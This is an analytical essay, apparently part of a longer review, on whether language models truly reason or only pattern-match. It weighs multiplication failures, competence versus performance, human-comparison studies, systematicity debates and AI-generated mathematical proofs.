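A model can fail at multiplication because it never learned the method or because the test conditions kept it from carrying the method out. Much of the dispute over the 2023 findings is about which of these explains the failures. The rest is about whether a model that fails on large problems was reasoning when it solved small ones.

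### From failure to pattern matching

The most sceptical reading of the 2023 results is an argument in five steps:

1. A model that had learned a general procedure would also solve problems larger than those in its training.
2. Models fail on larger problems, even after extensive training.
3. So they have not learned the procedure.
4. A correct answer comes either from a general procedure or from matching familiar pieces.
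5. So their correct answers on smaller problems come from matching too.

Dziri and colleagues come close to this argument, usually with hedges. They write that pattern matching "may be the cause behind correct model outputs", and that some tasks "may not possess the inherent compositionality they seem to have", because a model can find the answer through a shortcut. They are less cautious in their introduction, where they take the models' errors to suggest mostly "shallow, rote learning". They also set a high standard for what they call full mastery, which requires 100% accuracy both inside and outside the trained range. A model could fall well short of that and still have learned much of the method.

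Dziri was still cautious in January 2025, telling Quanta Magazine that on hard tasks models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen" in training, or might produce an approximation that can be wrong. The article went further and concluded that language models "are fundamentally matching the patterns they've seen", and that writing out a chain of thought only makes the matching more sophisticated. It also inferred from the mathematical work that some compositional task will always be beyond a given system's abilities. That is true of any finite solver, including a person with pencil and paper, so the existence of such a task does not show whether a system is matching patterns or reasoning.

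The same article describes a result that does not fit its conclusion well. Tom Goldstein and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave a transformer extra information about each digit's position as it learned addition. After training on 20-digit numbers, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the extra information. Andrew Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, took this as a sign that basic changes might bring a lot of progress without a new architecture.

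The argument's fourth step is also wrong because it leaves out methods that are neither general procedures nor recall of stored answers. A model may calculate with a method that works only on problems up to a certain size, as GPT-3 seems to have done after its scratchpad training, or combine rough rules about size and last digits, as some Llama models do. So even if GPT-3 never learned to multiply in general, its correct answers did not necessarily all come from matching.

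### Knowing a method and carrying it out

The first step has a different weakness. Plenty of people know long multiplication, but few could multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads. Linguists and psychologists call what someone knows competence and what they manage to do on a given occasion performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965.

In 2020, Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines, mainly with image recognition in mind. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they do know something about gravity and drop toys because their hands are clumsy. By contrast, Firestone attributes chimpanzees' failure to learn language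 to a lack of competence. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he still failed after the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

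Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend this to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and they describe three things that can hide it:

- **Extra demands in the test.** One study found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance on the task. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
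- **Too little computation.** A model that has to answer immediately resembles a student who fails a problem in their head but solves it once they have pen and paper.
- **Interference.** A small network can form a general method for modular addition while its memorized answers still get in the way.

Defenders of the sceptical reading can reasonably reply that Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 scratchpads for writing out intermediate steps, and the models still failed on larger problems. This looks more like a lack of reasoning ability than an obstacle to showing it.

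The reply holds for GPT-3. Its scratchpads probably never mentioned a thousands place, which explains why it did not learn a general method but does not mean that it had one. The reply has not held up for language models in general. GPT-5 got most of Kreitner and colleagues' multiplication problems wrong when it wrote almost nothing, but nearly all of them right when it could reason at length, so the lower score did not show that it was unable to multiply.

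Appeals to competence could be used to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a case where it is hard to tell whether a failure reflects a lack of competence. In a letter puzzle such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", models can match people, but they do worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this to show that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly without tools.

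Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at the cause of the failure. If the cause lies in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds, the test has added an outside obstacle. By that standard, running out of room to write is an outside obstacle to multiplying, but losing track of which column a digit belongs to is not, because tracking columns is part of the method.

They also warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability because it works differently from a person. An unfamiliar method of addition would count as competence if it worked generally, whereas a giant table of memorized sums would not, because it could not handle a new sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, and using that method does not count against it. Testing larger problems is a reasonable way to find out how far the method extends, which is what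 matters for competence.

### People who make similar mistakes

The sceptical reading often comes with a contrast, stated or implied, between models that match patterns and people who reason from principles. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested the claim about people with questions about everyday events. In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The answer is north, and it would be the same if the painting were a city.

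They gave 433 such questions to 46 models. Each of 142 people answered 55 of the questions, choosing between two answers each time. People got 71% right. They did better when the object was a distant city or landmark (64%) than when it was something nearby, such as a painting (58%), although the reasoning is identical. The model whose errors most resembled theirs, Gemma-4-12b, got 61% right and did worse on the same kinds of question. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, above the human average, and resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often make.

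Studdiford and Lupyan then searched Gemma-4-12b for attention heads that respond to the content of a question, such as whether it mentions a painting or a mountain, and for heads that respond to its structure, such as whether it says north or south. When they switched off the content heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the structure heads had less effect than switching off random heads. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday reasoning, and that people are too inconsistent to count as reasoners by the standard researchers apply to models.

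They also reject the defence that people's errors are mere slips. In a second group, people who saw a question again after getting it wrong tended to get it wrong again, and defended their answers in writing. (The main text gives the size of this group as 70 and the methods section as 49.) This rules out guessing and momentary lapses, but a lasting limit on performance could still explain the errors. For example, people reliably have trouble understanding sentences with several nested clauses, but linguists do not conclude from this that people don't know the grammar.

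Some of the human errors may come from how people understood the questions rather than from faulty reasoning. Told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Guessing would produce about 50%, so nearly everyone must have understood the stew question differently, perhaps assuming that Ali was about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity in their questions. They also treat arithmetic as a separate case, because people find it hard and do it with learned algorithms and paper. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about how people do long multiplication.

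Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found a large difference between people and models. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

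| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence of matching than falling accuracy on larger problems, because the altered riddles are no longer than the originals and are mostly easier.

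The comparison is not quite fair in Firestone's sense, however. The researchers ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people had as long as they liked. The models had also learned many of the riddles, while most of the people apparently had not. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few answers from people who had seen a riddle before, but those people were the most comparable to the models. Someone who has told the joke about the horse many times might well answer "Friday is the horse" without noticing the word "Monday".

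Gemini 3.1 Pro interpreted most of the altered riddles literally, while each of the other models treated more than a third of them as trick questions. Because this tendency varies so much between models with broadly similar designs, it is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the architecture.

### The systematicity debate

The question of whether neural networks can really combine parts is much older than language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human abilities are linked, so that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this systematicity and argued that neural networks could not explain it.

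Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) set out the systematicity argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. A symbolic system represents a sentence relating three people as I(a, b, c), a relation with three places. Because it builds the whole from separate parts, it can also build I(b, c, a), in which the same people fill different places. A neural network doesn't have to store the parts separately, so handling one sentence correctly doesn't guarantee that it can handle the other.

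Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds always behave systematically, and did not deny that a network could do so. Suppose a language has only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table listing all four would handle the language perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a neural network could match human systematicity if it practised combining newly learned words. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three for operations. If "dax" means a red disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs, then "fep blicket" should mean three discs of whatever colour "fep" is. Each time, the model was given a few examples from a new language and a question. One colour word appeared only on its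 own in the examples, and the question combined it with an operation.

Goodale and Mascarenhas raise three objections to Lake and Baroni's work. First, Lake and Baroni show how the network behaves but not why it must behave that way, so they do not answer the original question. Second, the method depends heavily on its training data. Every operation in training produced between two and eight discs, and the network struggled to learn rules even slightly outside what it had practised. Third, the network was not reliably systematic even on problems like those in its training, and irrelevant details, such as which nonsense word stood for what, could affect its answers.

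The objection about explanation matters for theories of the human mind, but no test score could answer it, so it has little bearing on whether a model can multiply. The other two objections are about behaviour and resemble what Dziri and colleagues found in GPT-3. But they concern one specially trained network and do not automatically apply to models with far broader training.

Wang and colleagues' transformer comes closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. It could state some made-up facts but could not use them as the second step in answering a question. Sharing parameters between the two halves of the network largely removed the problem, so in that case a change in the design did explain why the two abilities occurred together.

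Researchers often test systematicity by making problems longer, but Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, show that performance can also drop without added length. They trained small transformers to find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns one 6 × 6 grid of digits into another. The largest model solved 79.6% of new problems made in the same way as its training problems, compared with 55.3% of problems built from moves that partly cancel or hide one another's effects. On the longest problems of this second kind, it solved only 15.8%, but it did worse on the second kind even when solutions were no longer than those in training.

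The gap closed almost entirely when Qi and colleagues limited how the moves could interact or gave the model all the moves except the last. So the models could carry out familiar moves in new orders but had trouble working out which moves had produced a result. That trouble may be partly due to the difficulty of the task. Moves that hide one another's effects make the search harder for any solver, and these models wrote down only the moves, not the grids in between.

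### A spectrum between matching and stepwise reasoning

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, place pattern matching and reasoning at two ends of a scale, whereas the positions so far mostly treat them as alternatives. The scale measures how much of the preceding text a model needs to choose its next token. At one end, the model needs only the last few tokens and is reasoning step by step, while at the other it needs nearly all the text and is recognizing a pattern in the whole problem.

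A model could match memorized cases at every step and still be carrying out a general procedure, as in addition. Suppose a scratchpad writes the two digits of each column next to the incoming carry. There are 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so a model that has memorized 200 small cases can add numbers of any length. No model could memorize the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs.

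Nadgir and colleagues prove a version of this. They treat each stretch of c recent tokens as a node in a graph and each permitted next token as an arrow to another node, so that a complete piece of reasoning is a path through the graph. A path counts as covered if every arrow on it appears somewhere in the training examples. If the examples are random paths, the expected number needed to cover all but a share ε of the paths satisfies

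number of examples ≤ number of arrows / ε.

Covering 95% of paths therefore takes at most 20 examples per arrow. In the graphs they construct, the number of arrows can be a tiny fraction of the number of paths. Paths of at most 2c + 1 steps are enough to cover every arrow, even when the longest path is far longer. Experiments with transformers trained on such graphs supported this. In some cases, the models learned more than 95% of the paths from about one path in a hundred billion.

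The problem's structure has to be visible in the text. When Nadgir and colleagues renamed the tokens according to their position, the underlying problem stayed the same, but the transformers needed many more examples, as if they had to learn each step anew at every position. Dziri and colleagues' sample scratchpad names each digit's place, which would have a similar effect. On this account, GPT-3 failed on four-digit numbers because its training examples never included the steps for the thousands place.

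Nadgir and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. When the model wrote out the current equation after every operation, it was more accurate and needed fewer examples, but it was also easier to disrupt. If the researchers inserted a random operation, such as adding 5 to both sides, the model had to detect and undo it, and it often carried a mistake forward instead. A model that listed the operations without writing the current equation was no more accurate than one that answered straight away. The inserted operations disrupted it less, though, probably because its answer depended less on the steps. Something similar may explain the 2023 models' correct answers after faulty working.

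Larger models also show signs of this structure. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and a window of recent text less than a tenth as long as their usual reasoning. Both kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy on grade-school word problems and at least 65% of it on a set of difficult science questions. Most of the reasoning was evidently local, but distant text also mattered on the harder questions.

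If this account is right, it is more useful to ask how large the matched pieces are, and whether the model can use them anywhere, than to ask whether the model matches or reasons. Dziri and colleagues' hypothesis allows pieces of any size, from a one-digit product to almost the whole problem. It predicts failure on unfamiliar problems when the pieces are large, but if each piece is a single step that the model can use in any position, matching is hard to distinguish from the systematic problem-solving they found missing.

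### Mathematical discoveries as evidence

The recent evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the sceptical reading comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 and which limits how long a wave can stay sharply focused. People had previously proved only the two-dimensional case. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other well-known conjectures. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

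The argument from this achievement starts from the fact that a proof is a long chain of dependent steps, and one wrong step can invalidate it. Nobody had published this proof, so the model could not have recalled it. It must therefore be able to combine many steps correctly on an unfamiliar problem, which such models cannot do according to the sceptical reading.

A sceptic can answer that a model's success on long problems might be due largely to search and checking. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would produce a flawless 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts, and someone who published only that attempt would make the model look far more reliable than it is. If a checker tested each step before the model moved on, and the model retried any step that failed, it would need only about 1,010 attempts at single steps to finish the proof. Meyerson and colleagues' voting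 system worked in much this way on the Tower of Hanoi.

Some filtering certainly takes place. Scientific American reports that the prompt behind one successful OpenAI proof told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 parallel agents, a known way to reduce false proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI used expert feedback to judge that at least five of its attempts at a set of research problems were probably correct. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released on October 6 came from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them.

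But the details make a purely mechanical search unlikely. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of the October 6 results took between one and 20 million tokens. Even at 10,000 tokens per attempt, 23,000 attempts would take 230 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 and repaired 14, so the method for separating good proofs from bad, whatever it was, had mostly worked. These figures do not cover the local smoothing proof. Yang reports that its written version came on October 18 and its version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, came the next day. The order suggests that Lean was used to confirm a finished argument, not to guide the model towards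 it.

The models may well have caught many of their own mistakes. Mathematicians also work through drafts and ask colleagues to look for errors, so this is no reason to discount the result. But the proof is evidence about a model that has time to write and revise, not one that answers immediately.

A new proof also doesn't have to consist of new ideas. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says that some ideas the model presented without credit were very similar to ones already in the literature. Mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that one of his own, replacing a geometric object with one from another field, appeared in the model's October 6 solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be more different.

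If this counts as pattern matching, then so does much of what mathematicians do, and the term no longer describes a shortcoming. The proofs rule out the narrower claim that language models succeed only where their training data contained most of the solution. They also rule out any practical version of the error argument in which long chains of reasoning are bound to fail.

The failures cannot show how a model multiplies, or whether GPT-3 had learned to multiply. A model that proves a theorem over several hours may still get most 15-digit products wrong if it has to answer at once. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model left unsolved do not show that it cannot reason, because mathematicians had also failed to solve them.
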